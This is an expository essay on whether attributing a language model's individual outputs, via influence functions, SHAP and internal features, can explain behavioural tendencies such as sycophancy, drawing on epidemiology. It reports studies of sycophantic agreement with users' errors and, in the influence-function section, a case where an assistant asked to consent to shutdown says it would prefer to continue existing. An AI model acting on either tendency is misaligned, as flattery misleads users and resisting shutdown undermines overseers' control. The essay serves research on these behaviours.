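# Can explaining a model's individual outputs explain its behavioral tendencies?

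## Single outputs, tendencies and the two questions about them

People who study large language models ask two kinds of "why" question about them. One is why a model gave a particular user a particular output. The other is why it has a tendency, meaning a behavior it shows at some rate across many prompts, such as agreeing with users' mistakes (sycophancy), favoring some job applicants over others, or deceiving. Researchers can now often trace a single output to a phrase in the prompt or a component inside the network. They disagree about whether any number of such traces would explain a tendency, and much of the disagreement depends on how single outputs make up a rate.

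### From a prompt to an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-service system receives the tokens "refund", "order" and "please" and has four candidates for the next token. The network computes a raw score for each: 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. A standard formula, the softmax, then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, here 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. A real model does the same over a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

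The process is deterministic until the software picks a token. The software can always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case the toy system denies the request about one time in fifty. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probability is spread across the candidates. At 0.5 the top candidate's probability rises to 86.9%, and at 2 it falls to 45.3%. The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one, so an early draw can change the rest of the answer. For any one prompt, then, a model has a probability distribution over whole answers, and the user sees one draw from it.

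A model's outputs often vary even under greedy decoding (temperature 0), which should remove chance. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The differences came from rounding. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which it adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. When the engineers kept that order constant, all 1,000 completions were identical. A tester can therefore run a model without randomness, but has to do more than set the temperature to 0.

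### From answers to a rate

To measure a tendency, a tester fixes a set of N prompts and a judge. The judge may be a person or a simple rule, though it is very often another language model, and it labels each answer yes or no according to whether the behavior occurred. For each prompt i there is some probability pᵢ that a sampled answer earns a yes. The rate is the average of these probabilities:

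rate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

Testers can't observe pᵢ directly, so they estimate it by sampling one or more answers to each prompt. Under greedy decoding, every pᵢ is 0 or 1, and the rate is the share of prompts whose answer is labeled yes. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) defines its baseline sycophancy score this way, as the average of yes-or-no labels over neutrally worded prompts.

An average rate doesn't show how a behavior is distributed across prompts. A model with a rate of 10% could show the behavior every time on a tenth of the prompts, or a tenth of the time on every prompt. These two cases need different explanations.

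The rate also depends strongly on the prompts. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, put 20 everyday decisions to 106 models, asking about both options each time so that a model's own taste would cancel out. The models answered differently to three neutral questions about the same decision, the choice of a cat's name. They said yes 48% of the time on average when the user asked "Is Luna the better choice?" without mentioning the alternative, 31% when the prompt named both options, and 71% when it asked "Should I go with Luna?" Huang and colleagues found that, on one dataset of unsupported statements, adding a line asking for reassurance raised agreement by 22.4 percentage points over the neutral version, and an instruction to judge independently lowered it by 19.6. For this reason, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), who define propensities as systematic tendencies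 in behavior, warn in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that a single summary score is sensitive to a benchmark's mix of situations.

The measured rate of sycophancy also depends on the judge. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, since agreeing with a correct claim is not a fault. When they had three language models apply that definition to the same 28,402 responses, the models flagged 42.1%, 32.2% and 30.6%. Part of the difficulty is deciding how severe a response must be to count. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, compared a yes-or-no verdict with a graded severity score. The verdict was yes for 95.94% of the 246 most severe responses but for only 6.31% of the 1,760 responses at level 3, one step down. Simple arithmetic on those figures gives a sycophancy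 rate of about 4% using the verdict and about 23% if every response at level 3 or above counts.

This is perhaps less worrying for comparisons than for levels. All three of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' judges found that the responses people preferred were more agreeable on average. But judges can disagree about comparisons too. Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, tested ways of stopping models from deferring to stored notes about a user's beliefs. In 15 of 32 settings, their three judges disagreed about which of two defenses worked better.

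Judges are least reliable on single outputs, which matters for any project that starts from them. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), four judge models agreed unanimously on 70% of conversations, and the disagreements clustered where the model's stance was ambiguous. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human raters with model judges on 300 individual responses and found correlations between 0.14 (for deference) and 0.60 (for guardedness). Agreement improved substantially when the researchers averaged the scores for each model. A tester can therefore know a model's average fairly well and still be unsure whether a particular answer shows the tendency.

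### Four ways to credit one output

Per-example attribution is any method that credits one output to particular causes, and there are four kinds. Prompt-word attribution scores each prompt word by how much it contributed to the answer. Reasoning-step attribution does the same for each step in a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working toward its answer. Internal-feature attribution credits the answer to components of the network or to patterns in its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Training-example attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to the answer.

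*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that attribution methods for inputs, components and training data share core techniques and belong to one family. These methods also usually start from one output. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) object to this starting point for training data, arguing that a single example cannot capture a broad behavior such as sycophancy because a sycophantic reply can take many forms.

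### One example, four questions

In a hypothetical experiment, a tester chooses one wrong answer in advance for each of 1,000 factual questions. The model runs without randomness. It gives the chosen wrong answer on 120 questions (12%) when the user states that answer as an opinion, and on 40 (4%) when the user states no opinion.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) builds this pair of conditions for three open-weight models, using multiple-choice science questions. In its example, the correct answer is helium, and the user says they believe it is (B), hydrogen. The analysis keeps only questions that the model answered correctly without the user's remark and wrongly with it. That makes sense for studying a mechanism, but the rate of wrong answers after the remark would be 100% on those questions by construction.

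"Why did the model do that?" can mean at least four things here, because "why" questions usually leave out the "rather than what". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives the example of Susan, who steals a bike from a shop that catches every thief. She was arrested because she stole the bike rather than buying it, but stealing the shop's canoe instead would also have got her arrested. Similarly, in the case of the 1,000 questions, the user's stated opinion is a good answer to some versions of "why" but doesn't answer others.

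*Why this answer?* Answering this means explaining why the model gave one answer rather than another to the same question. The tester can run the helium question again without the user's remark. If the model now answers helium, the remark made the difference in this case; if it still answers hydrogen, it would have made the error anyway. Per-example attribution is well suited to this kind of question.

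Why did the model go along with the user on 120 questions and not on the other 880? The presence of an opinion cannot explain the difference, since all 1,000 prompts contained one. An explanation has to cite something that varies from question to question, perhaps how strongly the model favors the correct answer when the prompt contains no opinion, or how plausible the wrong answer is.

*Why is the rate 12% and not 4%?* The two conditions use the same model and questions and differ only in the opinion, so the opinion accounts for the gap of eight percentage points. The tester can establish this without explaining any of the 120 answers. However, the 4% deserves as much scrutiny as the 12%. Parikh measured how much agreement changed when the user turned a neutral question into a statement ending in "right?". Agreement fell by an average of 1.4 points compared with one neutral wording and 17.0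 points compared with another. Parikh writes that a score that subtracts a neutral condition "inherits that condition's level".

*Why does this model have a higher rate than another?* Suppose that a second model, given the same prompts, repeats the user's error on only 5% of them. Both models saw the same opinions, so the opinions cannot by themselves explain the difference. The explanation has to include how developers built and trained the two models. Gaps between real models can be very large. On a set of 20 questions that includes Parikh's about whether Luna is the better choice, GPT-3.5-Turbo said yes 91% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 said yes 24% of the time.

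### Four positions and two tests

The dispute is over whether explaining why a model gave a particular answer helps explain how often it behaves a certain way. One position holds that summing the credit assigned to causes over many answers explains the rate. Influence functions are well suited to such sums. They estimate how a measured behavior would change if one training example had slightly more weight. Opponents reply that a rate can have causes that are present in every case, so no single case reveals them and they can be found only by comparing groups of cases or different models. Some researchers who study the insides of models propose that one internal state, such as a direction in the activations that tracks sycophancy, explains both the single output and the rate. The remaining view is that these are separate questions, which philosophers would describe as concerning individual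 and general causal claims, and that an answer to one helps answer the other only under extra assumptions.

A successful explanation of a tendency should pass two tests. It should predict how often the behavior occurs on prompts that weren't used to build the explanation, and removing or strengthening the stated cause should change that rate accordingly.

Attempts to predict tendencies have had mixed results. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues estimated tendencies such as risk aversion on one benchmark and used them to predict behavior on held-out tasks. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) took on a harder problem. They pushed three models toward each of 24 traits and measured how the other traits changed. The best forecast of how fine-tuning (further training on a small, chosen dataset) would shift those other traits came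 from doing the same fine-tuning on different models, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Claude Opus 5.5, forecasting from descriptions of the experiment, reached about 0.35. The better forecast involved no explanation, which is a reason not to rely on prediction alone.

Chen and colleagues passed the test of change fairly cleanly. They disabled a small set of components that carried the user's opinion, and sycophancy fell substantially while accuracy on the plain questions hardly changed. Kowal and colleagues apply the test to training data by deleting the examples that their method ranks highest, retraining the model and measuring the trait again. But the test can mislead, because a rate can also fall for uninteresting reasons. When Sharma and colleagues deleted every stored note about the user, sycophancy dropped sharply, largely because the models had no notes left to misuse. Accuracy on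 one model was 13.51% with the notes deleted, against 43.99% with a selective filter. With the filter in place, the same team also pushed that model's activations away from sycophancy, and the sycophancy rate went from 35.80% to 31.32%. The drop was not statistically significant under any of the three judges' labels. The comparison used 149 items, and the team puts the uncertainty on a rate from a sample of about that size at roughly eight points either way, which is as large as the gap between 12% and 4%.

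## The view that explained outputs add up to an explained tendency

On the simplest view, a rate is nothing more than the outputs that make it up. For example, the model that went along with the user's error on 120 of 1,000 questions did so 12% of the time. On this view, someone who could fully explain all 1,000 answers, including the 880 in which the model didn't go along, would have nothing left to explain about that rate. A character in David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779) makes the same argument about matter, saying that if he had shown the cause of each of twenty particles, it would be unreasonable to ask him for the cause of the whole twenty.

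The argument also applies to differences between rates. If the user's opinion produced the wrong answer on 90 questions and prevented it on 10, the rate would rise from 4% to 12%, and those 100 changed answers would account for the whole rise.

Nobody has complete explanations of this kind for language models. Researchers do have scores that credit an output to its causes, so in practice the view is that averaging the scores for single outputs gives a correct score for the rate of a behavior. There is a proof of this for scores that credit outputs to training examples.

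### From one prompt to an average over prompts

Influence functions estimate the effect of giving one training example slightly more weight. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) sets out the derivation for language models.

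Training looks for the parameters θ (the numbers inside the network) that minimize the average loss over n training examples, where the loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model predicts example z. Call the best parameters θ*. Now give one example z a little extra weight, ε. The best parameters then depend on ε:

θ*(ε) = the θ that minimizes (1/n) Σₖ L(zₖ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction. Writing ∇ for the gradient, which is the list of slopes with respect to each parameter, this means that

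(1/n) Σₖ ∇L(zₖ, θ*(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ*(ε)) = 0

The equation holds for every small ε, so the derivative of its left side with respect to ε is also zero. At ε = 0 that gives

H · dθ*/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and so dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Here H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves around its minimum. The last step is to choose a quantity f that depends on the parameters, such as the probability of a certain answer, and apply the chain rule:

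I_f(z) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

This is the influence of z on f. Adding one more copy of z increases its weight by 1/n, so the predicted change in f is I_f(z)/n.

For example, if we fit a single number θ to 100 data points by least squares, the fitted value θ* is their mean. The formula predicts that adding another copy of a point 10 units above the mean will raise the mean by 0.1. The true increase is 10/101, or about 0.099.

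The result about averages takes one more line. Let f₁ to f_N be the probabilities of a sycophantic answer to N prompts, and let f̄ be their average, which is the rate. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so

I_f̄(z) = (I_f₁(z) + … + I_f_N(z)) / N

The influence of a training example on the rate is exactly the average of its influences on the individual prompts. This doesn't depend on the approximations in the derivation. If someone retrained the model without that example, the change in the rate would still equal the average change across the prompts.

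The equation also lets a researcher compute the gradient of the average first and multiply it by H⁻¹ once, which takes much less computation than repeating the calculation for every prompt. This gives a score for the rate without scoring any single output. Defenders of the view can say that this is the same information in a different order, but it also means that researchers don't have to explain the outputs one at a time.

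### Influence in models of up to 52 billion parameters

H has one row and one column for every parameter, so inverting it is infeasible for a large language model. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues instead used an approximation that treats the network's layers as independent, and applied it to four models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. They set f to the log probability of one particular completion, given its prompt.

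In one case the researchers studied, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and it replies that it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the most influential training passages only shared words with this exchange, such as "continue" and "existing", and one was about bishops after the American Revolution. For the largest, the most influential passage came from a story in which an AI named Hal pleads with its human crew to stay, and the next was about a man near death in a desert. The passages that influenced larger models were generally related by theme. In role-playing cases, the influential passages were mostly examples or descriptions of similar behavior, which the researchers took as a sign of imitation rather than sophisticated planning.

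The influence was also spread across many passages. A score of 1 would mean that one more copy of a passage multiplies the completion's probability by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no passage reached 1 for the eight completions whose scores the team plotted. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the completion. Explaining even a single answer therefore already meant adding up a very large number of small causes.

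These results concern individual completions and don't measure how often a model gives them. Grosse and colleagues also computed their scores on models that had not been fine-tuned, although many of the completions came from a fine-tuned assistant. They say the scores therefore show why a response was in the model's initial repertoire, rather than why the final assistant gave it. They did not retrain the large models to check the scores, which would have cost far too much.

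Later methods drop some of the classical formula's assumptions. The formula requires that training has reached a unique minimum, which is rarely true of neural networks, and it ignores when in training an example was used. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, start instead from unrolling, which follows an example's effect through every later update of the parameters. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that unrolling can also capture the effect of batch order. But full unrolling needs every intermediate version of the model. Bae and colleagues' shortcut divides training into segments and needs only a few saved versions, six in their experiments. It predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods did, especially for models with unfinished or multi-stage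 training. This helps the study of tendencies because developers train assistants in several stages.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, do without the Hessian. They sample many slightly different versions of the parameters around the trained ones, and record the loss on a training example and the quantity of interest for each version. The influence is the negative of the covariance between the two:

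influence of z on f = −Cov(L(z, θ), f(θ))

The influence is positive if f tends to be high in the versions that predict z well. The covariance with an average equals the average of the covariances, so researchers can also use this method to go from single prompts to a rate exactly.

### Averaging and clustering the credit for prompt words

The best-known scores for input features, including words in a prompt, are SHAP values, which are based on a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The method adds the features of the actual prompt to a baseline prompt one at a time and records how much each addition changes the output. A feature's credit, or Shapley value, is the average change from adding it, taken over all possible orders of adding the features.

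A prompt might have two features, a stated opinion and a confident tone. The probability of the wrong answer might be 4% with neither, 10% with only the opinion, 4% with only the tone, and 12% with both. Adding the opinion first raises the probability by six points, and adding it second raises it by eight, so the opinion's credit is the average, seven. Adding the tone first raises it by zero points, and adding it second raises it by two, so the tone's credit is one. The two credits sum to the full eight-point increase from 4% to 12%.

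Averaging such credits over many inputs gives global Shapley values. These are attractive here because, as *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022) states, they sum exactly to the difference in average output between two populations when researchers draw the inputs from one and the baselines from the other. If one population is prompts with a stated opinion and the other is prompts without, the sum is the gap between 12% and 4%. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) uses a similar sum to divide a model's accuracy among its input features.

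In practice, researchers usually average the absolute values, as *φ-Table* (2025) points out. This ranks features by importance but doesn't show which ones raise the output and which lower it. The credits also no longer add up to the gap.

An average can also blend quite different reasons into one list. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) proposes clustering the explanations instead. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner, and researchers use the name for models that reach right answers through irrelevant cues. The method makes a heatmap for each image, showing how much each part contributed to the model's decision. It then computes the similarity between every pair of heatmaps, treats the result as a network, and looks for tightly connected groups. A person can then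 inspect each group, which may reflect a distinct strategy. On recordings of the Atari games Breakout and Video Pinball, clustering the heatmaps revealed phases of play that were harder to find by clustering the game frames themselves. A follow-up, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), added scores that flag suspicious clusters automatically.

The additive view can accept the reason for clustering. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) observes that heatmaps for individual predictions can't establish that a model consistently avoids such shortcuts. Clusters of many heatmaps come closer to establishing this, because the size of each cluster indicates how much of the rate each strategy accounts for.

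Similar ideas have since been applied to text. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) explains a detector of machine-written dialogue, aggregating the explanations separately for each dialogue act (the function of an utterance, such as asking a question). In every setting tested, these aggregates were more relevant to individual predictions than a single global one. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) can measure each prompt token's effect on the whole probability distribution over the next token, whereas many methods measure its effect on the score of one candidate. Its distribution-level scores beat established gradient-based methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. This is a step toward explaining rates, which concern whole answers to many prompts, but the distribution covers only one token after one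 prompt.

### Cancellation

Suppose that one training example has influences of +0.4, +0.4, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.2 on the probability of a sycophantic answer to five prompts. The average is zero, so the example affects all five answers but not the rate of sycophantic answers across them. An opponent could say that explanations of the outputs include many causes that an explanation of the tendency should leave out.

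Defenders can accept this. Zero is the correct rate for those five prompts, and averaging produced it. The separate scores are also more useful than the average. If real users mostly send prompts like the first two, a tester who kept the scores can reweight them and predict an influence near +0.4, whereas someone with only the average would predict no effect.

But this reply assumes that the tester scores every prompt and keeps the signs, and testers often do neither. Someone who starts with a collection of sycophantic answers will tend to find the prompts on which the example encouraged sycophancy and miss those on which it prevented sycophancy. Averaging absolute values can also mislead, because it gives this example a score of 0.32, which might rank it high among the causes of the sycophancy rate even though it doesn't affect that rate.

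In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) measured what averaging loses inside a language model. They used GPT-2 Small, a very small model by current standards, and trained a simple classifier to read the sentiment of movie reviews from the model's internal features. They then used SHAP to attribute the classifier's predictions to those features, both for each sentence and as an average over sentences. To check these attributions, they switched features off and recorded the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

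Among the features that were active in a given sentence, the sentence's own credits had an average rank correlation of +0.14 with the direction of the effects. The averaged credits had a correlation of −0.31, so they tended to get the direction wrong, though they predicted the size of the effects at least as well. It is perhaps unfair to expect an average to predict the effects in each sentence, but the averaged credits also predicted the features' overall effects poorly, with a correlation of 0.26 for size and about zero for direction. Averaging can't be the only problem, because the single-sentence credits also predicted direction weakly, and averaging scores that barely track the effects in single cases won't produce a good account of the rate.

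### Log-probabilities and rates

Another objection is that influence scores often measure the wrong quantity. Grosse and colleagues scored the log-probability of one exact completion, whereas a rate counts every answer the judge labels yes, whatever its wording. A training example might make one flattering sentence more likely and another less likely without changing the rate.

Logarithms also distort the comparison between prompts. Suppose a training example raises the log-probability of a sycophantic answer by 0.1 on a prompt where its probability is 50%, and by 1 on a prompt where its probability is 0.01%. The second effect is ten times as large in log terms, but it adds less than 0.02 percentage points to the probability of sycophancy, while the first adds 5.3.

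There is a good reply, which is to make f the rate itself. Let J(y) be 1 if the judge labels answer y as sycophantic and 0 if not. The probability of sycophancy on prompt i is then the sum of J(y) · P(y | i) over all possible answers. A small change in a probability equals the probability times the change in its logarithm, and it follows that

influence of z on the rate = average of J(y) × (influence of z on log P(y | i))

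where the average runs over the prompts and over answers sampled from the model. In other words, sample answers as usual, score the influence of z on the log-probability of each answer that the judge labels yes, count the other answers as zero, and take the average. Log-probability scores for single outputs do add up to a score for the rate, so long as the sampling supplies the weights.

The recipe describes only tiny changes in an example's weight, and if an example has already eliminated sycophancy on some prompts, those prompts will produce no sycophantic answers to score. It also fails under greedy decoding, where a tiny change in the parameters almost never changes an answer, so nearly every influence is zero. It needs many samples and a judge that is reliable on single answers, which judges often aren't.

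Some researchers doubt that influence scores track behavior in language models at all. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that the scores performed poorly in most of their tests (*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, 2024). They blame errors in approximating the Hessian, fine-tuning that may not have converged, and the definition of influence, because changes in parameters don't necessarily correspond to changes in behavior. The first two are practical problems that the newer methods reduce but haven't eliminated. The third should matter less when f is the rate, since the formula then counts a change in parameters only to the extent that it changes the rate.

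### Redundancy

Suppose two training examples are duplicates, and either is enough to teach the model to defer to users. The rate is 12% if the training data contain one or both, and 4% if they contain neither. Removing either example alone doesn't change the rate, so the individual effects add up to zero, but removing both lowers it by eight percentage points.

A more serious problem for the additive view concerns the sum over causes. Averaging one example's effects over prompts is exact, but adding up the effects of several examples is only an approximation. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the first step of the mathematics, where the influence formula treats every effect as linear. The effects it calculates therefore always add up, even if the real effects of retraining don't.

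In linear regression, the size of the error is known exactly. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove that removing all c copies of a data point has

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one copy, where h is the point's leverage, a measure of how strongly it pulls the fitted line toward itself. With two copies and a leverage of 0.4, removing both has six times the effect of removing one. As h approaches 1/c the ratio grows without limit, and the case in which one removal does nothing is the extreme.

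Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested how much this matters for real data in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, with surprisingly favorable results. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets, covering tasks such as spam detection and predicting hospital readmissions. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups of training points, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data. They built many of the groups from similar points to try to make the approximation fail. They then compared the sum of the influences of the points in each group with the effect of retraining without that group. The rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.99.

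The sums mostly had the right sign but were too small, often by a wide margin, so they identified the groups that mattered most but did not accurately measure how much those groups mattered. For a tendency, a developer could use such sums to decide which data to inspect, but not to determine how many of the eight points those data explain. In another test, each group contained all the examples one paid worker had written for a language task, and the rank correlations were between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of the text.

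Koh and colleagues could not explain why the sums did so well. They showed that a sum can even have the wrong sign, and they left open whether the pattern would hold for neural networks. Heo and colleagues' results suggest that it often doesn't. They built groups of very similar examples for six combinations of dataset and model, most of them small neural networks. The correlation between summed influence and the effect of retraining ranged from strong to near zero. Adding a term for each pair of examples, which measures how much their effects overlap, improved the correlation in every case, by up to 0.67.

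They also used the scores to choose 5% of roughly 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model. Trained on the examples with the highest individual influence, the model averaged 57.3 on seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for examples chosen at random and 66.9 for those chosen by the method with the pairwise term. The highest-scoring examples probably did worse because they tend to resemble each other, so each one adds little to the rest. These tasks tested skills such as arithmetic, but the same problem would arise with a tendency that a model learns from thousands of similar conversations.

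Adding pairwise terms is a reasonable reply, but the explanation of the rate then includes facts about pairs that appear in no single example's score. Three or more examples can also overlap in ways that pairs don't capture.

Another reply is to keep adding up credits but calculate them as Shapley values, which work for training examples as well as words. Whichever duplicate is added first raises the rate by eight points and the other adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each a credit of four, and the credits add up to eight. However, removing one duplicate still changes nothing, and removing both still lowers the rate by eight points, so a developer who expects deleting one to lower the rate by four points will be wrong.

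### When credits that add up don't predict

The theorems in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) also center on the trade-off between adding up and predicting. They apply to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits for an input always sum to the difference between the model's output on that input and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's credit depends only on its own function. SHAP is both complete and linear, as is Integrated Gradients, another common method, which adds up slopes along a path from the baseline to the input.

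The theorems concern a user who wants to know what happens to the output when one feature moves within a distance δ of its current value. The output might rise, fall or stay the same, for example. The user sees only the attribution and has to decide between two candidate behaviors.

The main theorem has two conditions. One is about the feature and the baseline: the feature must be able to take a continuous range of values that extends beyond the neighborhood in question, and the baseline must put some probability on the part of that range outside the neighborhood. The other is about the models that the user considers possible. They must include every function that shows the candidate behavior inside the neighborhood and is piecewise linear, with two pieces, outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this. Under these conditions, every rule for deciding from the attribution obeys

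specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity here is the lowest probability, across all models with the first behavior, that the user correctly concludes the model has that behavior. Sensitivity is the same measure for the second behavior. A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

The proof relies on the fact that any attribution is compatible with any behavior near the input. One can build a model with any chosen behavior near the input, then change its output far from the input until the attribution takes any desired value. Completeness contributes to the problem because it makes the attribution depend on the distant baseline.

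A worst-case result might have little bearing on ordinary models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They show that for one-variable models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution, the credit at x = 1 has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time, provided the baseline average of xⁿ is between ½ and 1. They also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, then tried to infer from the attributions whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Simpler methods based on local slopes sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

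The theorem does not refute the additive view outright, because it covers attributions at a single input and doesn't rule out learning more from attributions at many. According to the paper, the proof carries over to discrete features with more than a few possible values. That excludes features that are simply present or absent, such as whether the user states an opinion. The credits in a global SHAP analysis still sum to the gap between 12% and 4%, but they may fail the test of change, since a large credit for a phrase doesn't guarantee that the rate will fall if users stop writing it. Correlated features are a further difficulty, as *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

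Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times. In one of their examples, a tester checks whether a model responds to any of 10 features. With about 20,000 runs, the tester can detect a response more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, as long as the output can't change too abruptly. The eight-point gap on the 1,000 questions came from this kind of comparison, with two runs per question.

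## The view that a rate has causes no single case reveals

The tester in the 1,000-question experiment found the eight-point gap because the model answered each question once with the user's opinion in the prompt and once without it. If every prompt had contained an opinion, the tester would have measured an error rate of 12% and had nothing to compare it with. Comparing the 120 wrong answers with the other 880 might have shown that the wrong ones came from harder questions. It would not have revealed the opinion's effect, even though removing the opinions would have cut the errors by two thirds.

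In epidemiology, Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, distinguished the causes of cases, which explain why one person falls ill and another doesn't, from the causes of incidence, which explain the rate at which new cases appear in a population. Rose argued that the two can be quite different, and that studying sick people one by one, or comparing them with their healthy neighbors, may never uncover the causes of incidence.

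### Cigarettes, soft water and blood pressure

For his simplest example, Rose imagines that everyone smokes 20 cigarettes a day. Researchers who compared lung cancer patients with healthy people would then find differences in susceptibility but not in smoking, and would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Rose grants that they would be right in one sense, since genes would determine who fell ill. But they would miss smoking, the one cause whose removal could make the disease rare.

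In one real example, death rates from heart and circulatory disease within Scotland showed no relation to the softness of the local water, because the water was soft everywhere. Across the whole United Kingdom, where water hardness varies much more between towns, the correlation between hardness and these death rates was −0.67. Rose called the harm from soft water only a possibility, but a study of Scotland alone could not have suggested it.

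Rose also compared the blood pressure of middle-aged men among Kenyan nomads and London civil servants. Within each group the men varied by about the same amount, probably for much the same reasons, which were mainly genetic. But the whole London distribution was higher, so high blood pressure was common in London and absent among the nomads. Researchers could understand completely why one Londoner had higher blood pressure than another and still not know why high blood pressure was so common in London.

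Even when researchers can identify the people at highest risk, those people may account for few of the cases. Rose's figures for Down's syndrome show this:

| Mother's age | Under 30 | 30–34 | 35–39 | 40–44 | 45 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk per 1,000 births | 0.7 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 13.1 | 34.6 |
| Share of all births | 78% | 16% | 5% | 0.95% | 0.05% |
| Share of Down's syndrome births | 51% | 20% | 16% | 11% | 2% |

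Mothers under 30 had the lowest risk but about half the cases, because there were so many of them. Similarly, a developer might find the prompts that most reliably make a model sycophantic, fix the model's behavior on those, and leave most of its sycophancy in place. That would happen if most of it came from ordinary prompts that only occasionally make the model sycophantic.

Rose thought that the two sets of causes are sometimes the same. Early studies of lung cancer happened to cover populations with about equal numbers of smokers and non-smokers, so comparing individuals revealed the same cause that explained the differences between populations. Such comparisons can reveal a cause only if it varies among the people in the study.

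### Little of the variance, most of the deaths

A cause can also look trivial even when it varies between individuals. *Economic and social determinants of disease* (Marmot, 2001), a commentary on Rose, reports that age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7% of the individual variance in lung cancer mortality in the first Whitehall study of British civil servants. Yet 95% of the lung cancer deaths were among smokers.

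The two figures are compatible because most smokers don't die of lung cancer, so knowing that a man smokes is a poor guide to his fate. For a yes-or-no outcome and a single cause that is either present or absent, the share of variance explained is

q(1 − q)d² / r(1 − r)

where q is the fraction of cases with the cause, d is the difference it makes to the risk, and r is the overall rate. Suppose that half of a group smoke, and that the risk of death is 4% for smokers and 0.2% for everyone else. Smokers then account for 95% of the deaths, but smoking explains less than 2% of the variance.

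The 1,000 questions give a similar result. Half of the 2,000 answers came after a stated opinion, which tripled the error rate from 4% to 12%. Yet the opinion explains only about 2% of the variance in whether an answer is wrong. A good explanation of a tendency may be nearly useless for predicting single answers, which is a reason to test it on rates.

The formula also applies to Rose's smokers. If everyone has the cause, q is 1 and the share of variance explained is zero, however large d is.

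### Two readings of Rose

On a modest reading of Rose's argument, a cause that every case shares can be detected only by comparing populations, but it still acts on each case. If everyone smoked, for example, cigarettes would still damage each smoker's lungs. On a strong reading, some causes exist only at the level of the population, so even a complete explanation of every case, taken one at a time, would leave them out.

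Marmot makes a related distinction. Comparing children within a village might show that those whose families boil their water are ill less often, whereas comparing villages might point to the need for a clean water supply. These findings differ largely because different exposures vary within and between villages, but Marmot also cites Amartya Sen's argument that famines don't occur in well-functioning democracies. Finding out why one starving child in a refugee camp died more slowly than another would contribute nothing to that insight.

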